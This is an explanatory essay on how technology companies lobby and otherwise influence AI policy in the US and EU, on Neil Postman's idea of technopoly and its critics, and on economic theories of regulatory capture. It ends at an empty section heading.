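# Technology-Industry Influence on AI Policy and the Idea of Technopoly

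## Who tries to influence AI policy, and how?

Technology companies and their investors try to shape the laws that govern artificial intelligence, as banks, drug makers and farmers do with the laws that govern them. They pay lobbyists, finance election campaigns, send their people into government and supply much of the language in which politicians discuss AI. Some critics think money is only part of the problem. They borrow the word "technopoly" from the American media critic Neil Postman, who used it in 1992 for a culture that takes its aims, authority and satisfactions from technology. They argue that people in such a culture cannot govern AI because they already defer to those who build it. Sceptics reply that industries have always lobbied and that legislatures have regulated many of them anyway. The dispute is about democratic oversight, which is the ability of elected bodies, and of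 agencies and courts answerable to law, to set binding rules for AI companies and enforce them.

### The companies and their opponents

Silicon Valley is a strip of northern California south of San Francisco, where Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta, Apple and Nvidia have their headquarters. Journalists also use the name for the whole industry. For example, Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) opens by saying that "Silicon Valley" has learned how to succeed in Donald Trump's Washington. Below, the name means the whole industry, since Microsoft and Amazon, both near Seattle, lobby on many of the same bills.

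Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, large companies with many businesses besides AI, are the technology industry's biggest political spenders. There is some overlap between this group and the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Alphabet's Google, for example, is a frontier developer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are younger frontier developers that do little besides AI. Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies and so care about the rules those companies will face. One of them, Andreessen Horowitz, paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times its 2024 figure, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Trade associations lobby for many firms at once. TechNet and NetChoice represent technology companies in general,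 while the Data Center Coalition represents the businesses that build and run the data centers AI depends on. The coalition spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

These companies want different policies. In Illinois in spring 2026, OpenAI supported a bill to shield frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic backed a different bill, which would require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Munis (2026), in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, calls the bills opposing.

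Other industries lobby against the AI companies, mainly over copyright. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and Bloomberg Government found that the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. Civil society groups have much less money and work mostly through publicity. Issue One, a bipartisan group that campaigns for political reform, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, compile many of the spending totals that newspapers print. Tech Oversight campaigns directly against the large companies, and wrote in *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* (2026) that the industry's "only path to winning is to buy the referees". Some advocacy groups side with the industry, including the American Edge Project, which Meta has helped finance.

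### Who makes the rules

In the United States, several bodies can make AI rules, and a company that fails to persuade one can try another. Congress can legislate for the whole country. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* cites a count of at least 99 AI bills introduced in the current two-year session, but in September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two bills on AI safety. The president can issue orders to federal agencies and make agreements with companies. On September 29, leading AI executives signed an accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) classes the accord among that month's voluntary measures. Agencies act under existing statutes, sometimes abruptly. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, and the company's models were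 offline while the two sides negotiated.

States pass their own AI laws, and most of the companies are based in the largest state, California. Any firm that dislikes these laws therefore has reason to seek preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision.

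In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the member governments amend and adopt them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to foreign companies that sell there, so American firms lobby in Brussels too. According to a Financial Times analysis reported by Kitson (2026) in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings with EU officials than any single European company.

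### Forms of influence

Lobbyists are paid to contact officials in order to change a law or government decision. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. They discussed topics including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

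A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter regulation of AI, planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic pledged $20 million to an opposing group, Public First.

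Political scientists use the term "instrumental power" for influence that a company gains by deliberate political action. According to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), for example, Meta worked behind the scenes to insert a clause into a Senate bill on children's online safety that would have given the industry total immunity from child-safety and privacy claims.

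A company has structural power when a government depends on its investment, products or expertise, and this power can influence policy without any lobbying. For example, the Trump administration has embraced a $500 billion project to build AI infrastructure, and officials who count on that construction have a reason to treat the companies building it leniently.

Discursive power is influence over the words, comparisons and assumptions people use to discuss an issue. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Bloomberg Government that AI is like the printing press, the combustion engine, electricity and the transistor. The comparison may well be right, but it also brings to mind inventions that spread widely and made countries rich, whereas a comparison with new medicines would bring to mind a regulator that must approve each product before it goes on sale.

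### What the companies spend

Instrumental power is the easiest kind to measure, because US law requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports. Lobbying firms report what each client pays them. Companies that employ their own lobbyists report their total lobbying costs, including what they pay to outside firms, so adding the two sets of figures would count some of the money twice.

Lobbying firms took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. They took in a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38% more than in the same quarter of 2024. Their total since the start of 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, is nearly $300 million.

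The older large technology companies' own reports show flatter lobbying spending. Meta spent $8 million in the first quarter of 2025. In the second quarter, Meta spent $5.8 million, Amazon $4.5 million and Google $3.2 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). In the third quarter, Meta again spent $5.8 million, while Amazon spent $4.4 million and Google $3.6 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Meta was still the top spender among the large technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

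The steep growth in lobbying spending is at the frontier developers. Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbyists in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It spent $3.1 million in 2025 and had passed $3.5 million by mid-2026. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million by POGO's count, 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier.

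The table sets out the first two quarters of 2026 for six companies, using the totals that Issue One compiled.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Per day, April–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1m | $5.99m | $66,000 |
| Alphabet | $4.1m | $5.3m | $58,000 |
| Microsoft | $2.6m | $3.0m | $33,000 |
| Anthropic | $1.6m | $1.97m | $22,000 |
| Nvidia | $1.3m | $1.25m | $14,000 |
| OpenAI | $1.0m | $1.2m | $13,000 |
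| Total | $17.7m | $18.7m | $206,000 |

The second-quarter total of $18.7 million works out to roughly $206,000 a day over 91 days, which is a reasonable estimate but not an exact figure. Using Axios's figures for the same quarter, $3.57 million for Google and $2.69 million for Microsoft, would lower it to about $183,000. Part of the difference is probably because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, so the total depends on which filings one counts. POGO uses another method. Its growth rate implies about $6.1 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the second quarter, compared with $4.4 million in the table, so its third-quarter total can't be added to the table as the next column. Issue One's data omits Amazon, which spent $4.4 million in the first quarter.

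All of this is tiny compared with what these companies spend on data centres. Meta told investors in January 2026 to expect capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion that year, mainly for data centres and their computers. Even the lower figure is about $315 million a day, nearly 4,800 times its daily spending on federal lobbying in the second quarter. Meta could spend ten times as much on lobbying and its shareholders would hardly notice, which should worry anyone who thinks that money buys policy. But if money reliably bought policy, it would be odd for a company with so much at stake to spend so little on it. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle about American politics in 1972, and nobody has fully settled it, so the size of a lobbying budget is poor evidence of its effect.

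### What the reports leave out

A company's lobbying total covers every subject, and the law does not require a breakdown. In one quarter of 2025, Amazon reported lobbying on satellite communications, music licensing and telehealth as well as AI. Bloomberg Government's $130 million figure counts the whole payment on any filing that mentions one of many keywords, including "robotics" and "smart glasses". Company totals and the Bloomberg Government figure therefore both overstate spending on AI policy in the narrow sense.

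Other gaps instead make the reported totals too low, so the true total is unknown. Federal reports do not cover advertising, public relations, grants to think tanks, or lobbying in the states, where much AI law is made. If lobbying takes up less than a fifth of the time a person works for a client, that person need not register as the client's lobbyist, even if they are well connected. Forbes Tate Partners, one of the 20 lobbying firms with the most AI revenue in 2025, advises the AI defence company TurbineOne on its messaging but is not registered to lobby for it, so the reports omit those fees. They also omit gifts to a president's favoured causes, such as the money Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged for Trump's White House ballroom, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026).

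### People who move between firms and government

The six companies in the table paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Many lobbyists used to work for the people they now lobby. Ryan McConaghy, a partner at Forbes Tate, was once a senior adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. Dan Greenwood, who handled relations with Congress for the White House in Trump's first term, now heads the defence practice at BGR Group. The firm's AI revenue rose 107% in 2025, when its clients included Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz.

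Technology executives and investors have also moved more visibly into government advisory roles. In 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta joined a White House council that advises on AI, along with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen. Issue One noted that Zuckerberg's appointment was announced hours after juries in two states had found Meta negligent towards children.

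The sharpest argument has been over David Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, whom Trump chose in December 2024 as his White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks served as a "special government employee", who can work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping a private job. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but allows waivers when the interest is too small to be likely to affect their service. Sacks sold some holdings and received waivers for others. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies might help. His spokeswoman called the claim of a conflict of interest false and said that government service had cost him money. The White House called his knowledge of the industry an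 asset.

Both sides can be right about the facts, because a waiver settles only whether Sacks broke the law. His career, friends and fortune all come from venture capital, and the White House hired him partly because he sees AI as venture capitalists do. His position also mattered to firms that disagreed with him. After Sacks and Anthropic quarrelled in public in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a post that stressed the company's cooperation with the administration.

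### The case for lobbying

Lobbying has a respectable defence. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right "to petition the Government for a redress of grievances", and a company that will have to comply with a law has an obvious grievance to bring. The EU's treaties require its institutions to maintain a dialogue with representative associations. A ban on lobbying would restrict the musicians and the safety campaigners as well as Meta.

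Lobbyists also explain Washington to companies and technology to officials. Ian Kalin, TurbineOne's chief executive, told Bloomberg Government that his company needed "expert guides" to Washington, and that some people in government, like much of the public, cannot tell ChatGPT from Google's Gemini. The political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying works mostly as a subsidy: lobbyists give information and labour to legislators who already agree with them, and seldom change anyone's mind. If so, lobbying is dangerous mainly because one side's allies in Congress get far more help than the other's, and less because lobbyists corrupt opponents.

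Anthropic lobbies on safety standards and the record industry lobbies on copyright, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His claim is closer to the truth for people who have no business interest at stake, such as parents or workers who fear for their jobs. They have the same right of petition as Alphabet, but not its 111 paid lobbyists. An expert paid by a company also has little reason to volunteer facts that would hurt it.

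### Four tests of oversight

Since heavy spending proves neither that the industry wins nor that it loses, the better evidence is what happens to the rules. Oversight of AI is succeeding to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. **Elected bodies can pass binding rules that powerful firms oppose.** A voluntary accord does not count, and a law that the largest companies asked for counts for less than one they fought.
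2. **The rules survive.** Opponents who lose a vote can still go to court, seek preemption, or press for delays and amendments before the rules take effect.
3. **Agencies and courts enforce them.** That takes staff, money and penalties large enough to matter to a company that spends $315 million a day on construction.
4. **Officials have information that does not come from the firms.** They can get it from government scientists who test the models themselves, from independent researchers with real access, or from employees whom the law protects when they report a danger.

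## What is a technopoly?

Before legislators can pass binding rules for a technology, they have to believe that they are entitled to judge it and, if necessary, refuse it. In *Technopoly*, Postman (1992), a communications professor at New York University known for his criticism of television, argued that Americans were losing that belief. He wrote mainly about assumptions shared by the whole society, including its legislators, and little about money or lobbyists.

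### Three kinds of culture

Postman sorts cultures by how their tools relate to their beliefs. He calls every culture before the seventeenth century a tool-using culture. In such a culture, people make tools to solve pressing physical problems or to serve religion, art and ritual, and their beliefs limit how they may use those tools. Pope Innocent II forbade Christians to use the crossbow on one another, and the samurai followed strict rules about when a warrior might use each of his two swords. A tool-using culture can still have many machines. Medieval Europe had windmills, paper mills and spectacles, but its people looked to theology to learn how they should live.

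In a technocracy, tools become central to how people think, and tradition, politics and religion have to adapt to them. Postman traces the Western technocracies to the mechanical clock, the printing press and, above all, the telescope. Medieval Christians believed that the earth stood still at the centre of the universe and took this as a sign that God had a special interest in them. When Galileo used the telescope to undermine this astronomy, he also weakened the comfort people took from it, though he was a believer and did not want to.

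Postman calls Francis Bacon, the English statesman and essayist who died in 1626, the first man of the technocratic age. Bacon made no scientific discoveries, but he taught that science should aim to improve human life through invention, and that people can go on improving it indefinitely. The idea took about 150 years to catch on. Postman dates the first true technocracy to James Watt's steam engine of 1765 or, alternatively, to 1776, when Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*. He credits this stage with public education, mass literacy and political freedom, and he thinks that older beliefs survived alongside the machines. Mark Twain, for example, wrote lovingly about the output of cotton mills and also wrote *Huckleberry Finn*.

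A technopoly arrives when the older beliefs stop competing. Postman calls it "totalitarian technocracy", though he has nothing like a police state in mind. Other ways of living stay legal and may even stay popular, but people no longer see them as serious options. He finds an early symptom in the autumn of 1910, when railways in the north-eastern United States asked the Interstate Commerce Commission to let them raise freight rates. Louis Brandeis, the lawyer opposing the increase, called engineers and managers as witnesses. They testified that the railways could pay higher wages and still cut their costs if they adopted "scientific management", a system that Frederick Taylor had devised for factories. Taylor studied workers' movements with a stopwatch and replaced their judgement with rules. In his book of 1911 Postman finds the assumptions of a technopoly set out for the first time:

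- Efficiency is the main goal of human work and thought, and perhaps the only one.
- Technical calculation is always better than human judgement.
- Anything that people cannot measure either does not exist or has no value.
- Experts should guide and conduct the affairs of citizens.

The railway case does not support his argument well. By his own account, the commission refused the increase mostly because the railways were already making enough money, and its members did not rely on Taylor's theory. A public agency listened to the efficiency experts and then decided for its own reasons, which is roughly how democratic oversight should work.

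### Why too much information weakens institutions

Postman thought that a flood of information had pushed America from technocracy into technopoly. He used to tell colleagues about studies he had made up, such as one showing that people lose weight if they add three chocolate eclairs a day to a normal diet. About two-thirds of them believed him, or at least did not wholly disbelieve him. He offered this as a joke and it proves little, but it illustrates his idea that new facts don't surprise people who have no settled picture of the world, because there is nothing for the facts to contradict. Similarly, a person turning over cards from a new pack, which comes in order, is surprised when the three of diamonds follows the nine of spades, but would not be surprised by any card from a shuffled pack.

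Institutions used to give people a picture of what matters, largely by keeping information out. Judges exclude hearsay, universities leave astrology off the timetable, parents decide what children may hear, and a political party gives its members a rough idea of whom to trust. Each of these institutions works from a theory of what matters. When printing produced the first glut of information, Europeans had more than two centuries to build institutions that could cope with it. England, for example, went from 34 schools in 1480 to 444 in 1660. The telegraph, photography, broadcasting and computers then came in quick succession, leaving no comparable time to adapt.

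New technology increases the supply of information, which strains the institutions that filter it. People then add further controls, but many of these are themselves technical and produce still more information, until nobody can manage the supply or say what it is for. Postman describes three technical controls. Bureaucrats use forms to reduce a situation to a few boxes. Experts each sift the information in a single field. Testers and pollsters turn something complicated, such as intelligence or political opinion, into a number.

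Postman accepts all of this in rocketry or sewer construction, where everyone agrees on the goal. He thinks it is disastrous in education, law and family life, where people first have to decide what they want and cannot do so by considering efficiency. If he is right, AI laws that mainly require companies to publish documents have a problem, because an agency could receive thousands of pages of test results and be no closer to deciding which risks the public should bear.

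### Knowledge monopolies and computers

Neil Postman's *Technopoly* opens with a story from Plato. The god Theuth shows King Thamus his invention, writing, and promises that it will improve the Egyptians' memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that an inventor is not the best judge of his own invention, and that people who rely on writing will seem wise without being wise. Postman argues that people who master any new technology likewise gain unearned authority and prestige from those who have not mastered it. He calls the result a knowledge monopoly. The winners encourage everyone else to be enthusiastic about the technology, and both winners and losers come to mistake the winners' technical skill for wisdom. As a result, hardly anyone asks whose power the technology will increase and whose it will reduce.

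None of this requires a conspiracy, since nobody can foresee who will benefit most from a new technology. Benedictine monks developed the mechanical clock to pray at the right hours, but merchants and employers got the most use out of it.

Postman considered the computer a near-perfect machine for a technopoly because its admirers claimed that it thinks better than people do. He quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that people will be lucky if intelligent machines keep them as pets. He also quoted John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and held that even a thermostat has beliefs: that the room is too hot, too cold or just right. Postman replied that McCarthy had redefined "belief" to cover only behaviour, and that machines handle symbols without understanding or feeling anything. He thought that a machine could simulate human mental life only "in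 some limited respects". The AI systems of 2026 make that estimate look much too low, and in many fields it is now reasonable to expect a computer to reason better than most people.

His worry about responsibility has held up better. As a university administrator, he noticed how obediently people accepted any explanation that began with "The computer shows". Officials who can blame a computer no longer have to answer for their decisions, and the public forgets to ask who chose the data and assumptions. The problem grows as computers improve, because people have less reason to question a machine that is usually right.

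### Postman's sources and his remedy

The idea of knowledge monopolies comes from Harold Innis, a Canadian economic historian who studied how new media shift control of knowledge from one group to another. Postman took the saying "The medium is the message" from Marshall McLuhan, another Canadian, and read it to mean that every tool inclines its users to see the world in a certain way, so that to a person with a computer everything looks like data. Postman also names the French sociologist Jacques Ellul among his predecessors. Ellul's *The Technological Society*, published in English in 1964, describes "technique", meaning standardised and efficient methods of every kind, as growing by its own logic and outside human direction. Postman, too, often writes as though technology had a will.

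As a remedy, Postman argues that the individual should become a "loving resistance fighter" who keeps faith with America's founding ideals and never regards any technology as natural or inevitable. Such a person ignores an opinion poll until they know what the pollsters asked and why. For society, Postman proposes a new school curriculum in which teachers would present every subject through its history. Pupils would also study the philosophy of science, the workings of language, the history of technology and comparative religion.

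In the same chapter he spends a couple of sentences on laws and policies, granting that political action is useful and mentioning the environmental movement and possible legal limits on computer technology. He did not expect his curriculum to stop the trend. The chapter offers little to anyone who wants to govern AI, because even if schools adopted the curriculum now, its pupils would not reach Congress for decades.

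### How a technopoly differs from a strong lobby

A technopoly would survive reforms to lobbying and campaign finance that might severely weaken an ordinary lobby. Suppose every technology company stopped lobbying and giving to campaigns tomorrow. If money is what keeps AI law weak, the law should get stronger within a few years. In a technopoly it would stay weak, because legislators would still assume that AI is coming whatever they do, ask engineers how society ought to respond, and treat greater efficiency as a decisive argument.

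A strong lobby can also exist without a technopoly. American sugar growers have kept import limits in place for decades, but people don't look to them for guidance on what schools should teach. A technopoly differs from discursive power that companies use as a tactic, because in a technopoly the executives believe what they say about progress as sincerely as their customers do.

The thesis is too big to test whole. It does contain three smaller claims that evidence could count against.

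The idea of technopoly includes three claims that can be tested against evidence. The first is that people cannot imagine refusing a technology. Polls on AI are relevant evidence, as are cases in which a town, trade union or parliament turns a technology down. The second is that institutions lose the ability to judge a technology. This would be false of an agency that had the staff and skill to test AI models by standards the developers did not supply, and the courage to act on the results. The third is that people grant technical experts authority outside their competence. Evidence on whom lawmakers consult can test this claim, which would be wrong if they listened to AI engineers on how models work but went to other people for advice about jobs, schools and war.

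### Objections to Postman's argument

Many critics accuse Postman of technological determinism, the belief that a technology's own properties determine how a society will change. He gives them cause when he writes that a technology, once admitted, "plays out its hand". But his own history includes many human decisions. He reports that in 1370 King Charles V ordered the citizens of Paris to regulate their working lives by the bells of the palace clock. The clock made this possible, but it was still the king's decision. Postman also accepts that a culture may keep a technology out altogether, which a strict determinist could not. A milder version of his view seems right, in which a tool's design makes some uses easy and others hard, and people used to the easy ones forget that they had a choice.

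In *Media Society* (2003), the sociologists David Croteau and William Hoynes object that arguments like this underestimate the people who use a technology. Russell Neuman, who studies media audiences, suggests that ordinary people skim and filter information with some skill and look for what they want. If so, the excess of information may do less harm than Postman feared.

Alexander Star made the objection that matters most for AI when he complained in *The New Republic* in 1992 that Postman had neglected the "actual development, adaptation and regulation of technology". The historical record supports him. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs work before selling them. In 1971 it stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner, and two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land. Americans thus rejected a faster and more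 impressive machine during what Postman considered a technopoly. A defender of Postman could reply that regulators ask narrow questions, about noise or side effects, and seldom ask whether a technology will make life better. That is often true, but such questions were enough to stop the airliner.

In *Living in a Technological Culture* (1995), the philosophers Mary Tiles and Hans Oberdiek question the values behind this pessimism. Critics who think technology has overrun culture tend to assume that people find freedom and fulfilment in art, learning, friendship or religion. An optimist may find them in using reason to control nature and serve human ends, which is also a view about how to live. Postman partly concedes this when he says that most medieval people were poor and powerless, and that their descendants would probably not have gone back. A patient who chooses penicillin over prayer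 may have thought carefully about the choice. Light regulation of AI is therefore weak evidence of a technopoly by itself, because a country might weigh the risks and decide it wants the benefits. The evidence would be stronger if its legislators had never seriously considered an alternative.

Rob Horning, in *The postman always rings twice*, criticises Postman from the left. He thinks Postman leaves out capitalism by treating a struggle between groups with money at stake as a clash between ways of knowing. Resistance then becomes a matter of private self-discipline, and technology looks too powerful for anyone to regulate. This is a little unfair to a writer who devotes pages to factory owners and robber barons, and who says that entrepreneurs exploit American optimism because it would be bad business to reveal the costs. But Postman never asks how much the ownership of a technology changes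 its effects. He blamed television itself for making public life trivial, yet the same invention produced very different programmes in Britain and America. Until 1955 the BBC, funded by a licence fee that viewers paid, was Britain's only television broadcaster, while American networks relied on advertising. Ownership and law must explain a good deal of the difference.

Horning also quotes Postman's earlier book, from 1985, which says that Americans "will not shut down any part of their technological apparatus". But the Environmental Protection Agency had banned almost all uses of the pesticide DDT 13 years before. Horning recognizes that this kind of fatalism does political harm, because people who believe that nobody can govern a technology have little reason to try. A critic who tells voters that AI is beyond their control may help the companies that want to avoid regulation.

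### The word in the AI debate

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in *It's Time to Dismantle the Technopoly*, a December 2023 essay for The New Yorker. He begins with his 2016 *New York Times* article, which advised readers to quit social media for the sake of their careers. Two weeks later the paper printed a rebuttal, which was unusual, and Newport came to see this as a technopoly defending itself by making an alternative invisible. The example fits badly because the article topped the paper's list of most-emailed pieces and got him onto Canadian radio, so many people saw the alternative and some of them disagreed with it. If silence and loud argument both count as signs of a technopoly, no evidence could count against one.

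The rest of the essay is more hopeful. In *Standing Up to Technology*, a summary on his own website, Newport wrote that the age of technopoly "seems to be ending". He thinks Americans grew warier of Silicon Valley after the 2016 election, because of foreign disinformation and the misuse of Facebook data. He notes that when Congress pressed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about the harms of AI, Altman discussed how the company should do its work but avoided discussing why it was doing it. Others had resisted. Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that limits the use of AI in writers' rooms, and the Authors Guild sued OpenAI for training its models on copyrighted books. The US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, suggested that parents work together to keep their children off social media until 16 or later.

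Newport calls this attitude "techno-selectionism". In his view, inventors should keep experimenting, but people should reject inventions that clearly do more harm than good, even popular ones, and should block AI from some settings while welcoming it in others. He admits that people may select badly, and gives refusing vaccines as an example. ArnoldIT's *Want to Fix Technopoly Life?* (2023), a sardonic blog post, asks who "we" are in the essay's closing appeal that "we" reassert control over technology. The question matters because the screenwriters had a union and a contract to negotiate, so they could refuse together and enforce their refusal. Most parents, readers and office workers have no such body except their legislature. Newport mentions "civic regulation" as one of several means of selection, but it is probably the most important one for technologies that people cannot avoid individually.

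Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who admires Postman, is more pessimistic. In *From Tech Critique to Ways of Living*, published in The New Atlantis, he groups Postman with Ivan Illich, Ursula Franklin and Albert Borgmann under a "Standard Critique of Technology". He considers the critique correct but "utterly powerless", because it appears mostly in books, which few people read, and because most people choose whatever saves them mental effort and keeps them in step with their friends. Jacobs looks for help in Daoism, particularly a verse of the *Tao Te Ching* about villagers who own powerful tools and contentedly leave them unused. Like Postman's, his alternative has little room for law, so he is describing the failure of an argument that hardly anyone had tried to turn into policy.

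The critique is also less obscure than it was. Nicholas Carr returned to Innis's warnings about communication in a winter 2025 essay for The New Atlantis. Paul Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine*, which draws on Ellul, came out later that year and reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, according to a 2026 article in The Spectator. The article adds that the market absorbs dissent so efficiently that nobody can tell the critique from the merchandise. Even so, a bestseller about refusing technology is hard to reconcile with the claim that people cannot imagine refusing it. A weaker claim may still hold, that people can imagine refusing but doubt it would make any difference.

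Many writers now use "technopoly" loosely, to mean only rule by technology firms. Jacobs does so in the first sentence of *After Technopoly*, where he describes it as the rule of everyday life by "those who make and deploy technology". He later returns to something closer to Postman's meaning, saying that chief executives are as much in thrall to the system as the meekest user. In *Neil Postman's 'Technopoly'*, Julian Girdham, an English teacher in Ireland, also mixes the two meanings. Most of his essay applies the book to AI in schools, in Postman's own sense. But Girdham, who began writing the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, also points to the technology billionaires who stood near Trump at the ceremony, and suggests that Postman might have called a sequel *Technocracy*.

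Postman used "technocracy" for an earlier and milder stage than technopoly. The Atlantic (2024) used the word in its more usual political sense when it accused Silicon Valley's leaders of "authoritarian technocracy", an antidemocratic ideology that they cover with talk of reason and progress. That charge concerns a group of powerful people and what they want. Voters can resist such people once they notice them, and a legislature that defeats the companies on an important bill shows that they do not rule. A single defeat would be weaker evidence against a technopoly in Postman's sense, because legislators might beat the companies on liability or copyright and still never ask whether schools or armies should use AI at all.

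## When does influence become regulatory capture?

Postman's argument concerns what a whole society takes for granted. Economists and political scientists use "regulatory capture" for a narrower concern, that an industry may through its own efforts shift the rules that govern it away from the public interest and towards its own. In AI debates, people often apply the term to any friendly meeting between a minister and a chief executive. Used this way, it means little more than "lobbying", and it is unclear whether the speaker is alleging that the industry tried to shift the rules or that it succeeded.

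### Why a small group can beat a large one

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) gives the best-known explanation of regulatory capture, though it never uses the phrase. It argues that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Because a state can force people to act or to pay, which no company can do, industries seek subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices from it. Stigler thought an industry would usually prefer barriers against new competitors to cash subsidies, because new competitors would claim a share of the cash. He noted that America's Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served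 two or more and so competed with the trains.

Voters far outnumber companies, so Stigler had to explain why a democracy would put up with this. His answer is easier to see with some invented numbers. Suppose Congress is considering dropping an AI safety rule. Without the rule, each of five companies would gain $100 million a year and each of 250 million adults would lose $4 a year. The public's loss of $1 billion is twice the companies' gain, so well-informed voters would keep the rule. But each company could spend $20 million fighting it and, if the rule were dropped, still be $80 million better off within a year. A citizen who spends an hour reading about the rule has probably already used more than $4 worth of time, and one more letter to Congress will hardly affect the result.

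If the citizens each gave a dollar, together they would have $250 million to the companies' $100 million. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why this seldom happens. People who keep their dollar still get the rule if enough others pay, so most of them keep it. Five companies can avoid this problem because they can meet in one room and see who hasn't paid.

We would therefore expect AI companies to meet the strongest opposition where someone else also has a lot to lose. The record industry's lobbying on copyright fits this prediction well. By contrast, hardly anyone has such a concentrated stake in preventing a disaster that may never happen.

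Still, Stigler claimed too much. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point to the environmental and consumer rules that American governments adopted despite industry opposition. Within about a decade of his article, the federal government had also deregulated airlines and trucking, removing the sort of barriers he had described. His statistical evidence was also weak. He found that states where railways carried freight over longer distances allowed heavier trucks, and inferred that railways there fought trucks less because they had less to fear from them. But those states may have been more sparsely populated, which would make heavy trucks less dangerous, so a legislature that cared only about public safety might have set similar limits.

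### What a claim of capture has to prove

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and David Moss, a professor at Harvard Business School, wanted a standard for telling these explanations apart. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which they edited, they reserve the term "capture" for regulation that moves from the public interest towards the industry's interest "consistently or repeatedly", and does so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they had noticed that most people who allege capture make no serious effort to establish a cause. Under their standard, an accuser must show what the public interest was, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry's action caused the move.

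The hardest part of identifying capture is often establishing why oversight was poor. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a columnist in the Wall Street Journal wrote that the agency overseeing offshore drilling had "operated as a rubber stamp for BP" and called this a striking example of capture. In a book chapter, Christopher Carrigan offered another explanation: politicians of both parties had wanted more offshore oil and the revenue it brought, and the agency had delivered both. Oversight was poor on either account, but on Carrigan's the fault lies largely with elected politicians and the voters who liked cheap petrol.

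Defining the public interest is also hard, since everyone claims to serve it. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that it could be found in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. By that standard, an agency that enforces a clean-air law weakly after pressure from polluters has departed from the public interest. American AI policy mostly lacks such a standard because Congress has passed so little law on the subject. And if an industry wants no law and gets none, policy has not changed, so anyone alleging capture has to argue about what legislators would have done without the companies' influence. A bill that legislators amended in public over successive drafts provides much better evidence, and California has produced several.

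Moss and Carpenter stress in the book's conclusion that capture also comes in degrees. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or with a complete replacement. In weak capture, an industry weakens a rule but the public still gains from having it. Showing that an industry has captured a law is therefore not enough to justify repeal, because repealing a weakly captured law would make things worse. Some writers, such as Dickinson (2026) in *Law Proofing the Future*, treat the danger of capture as a reason to pass fewer AI laws.

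### Deference without payment

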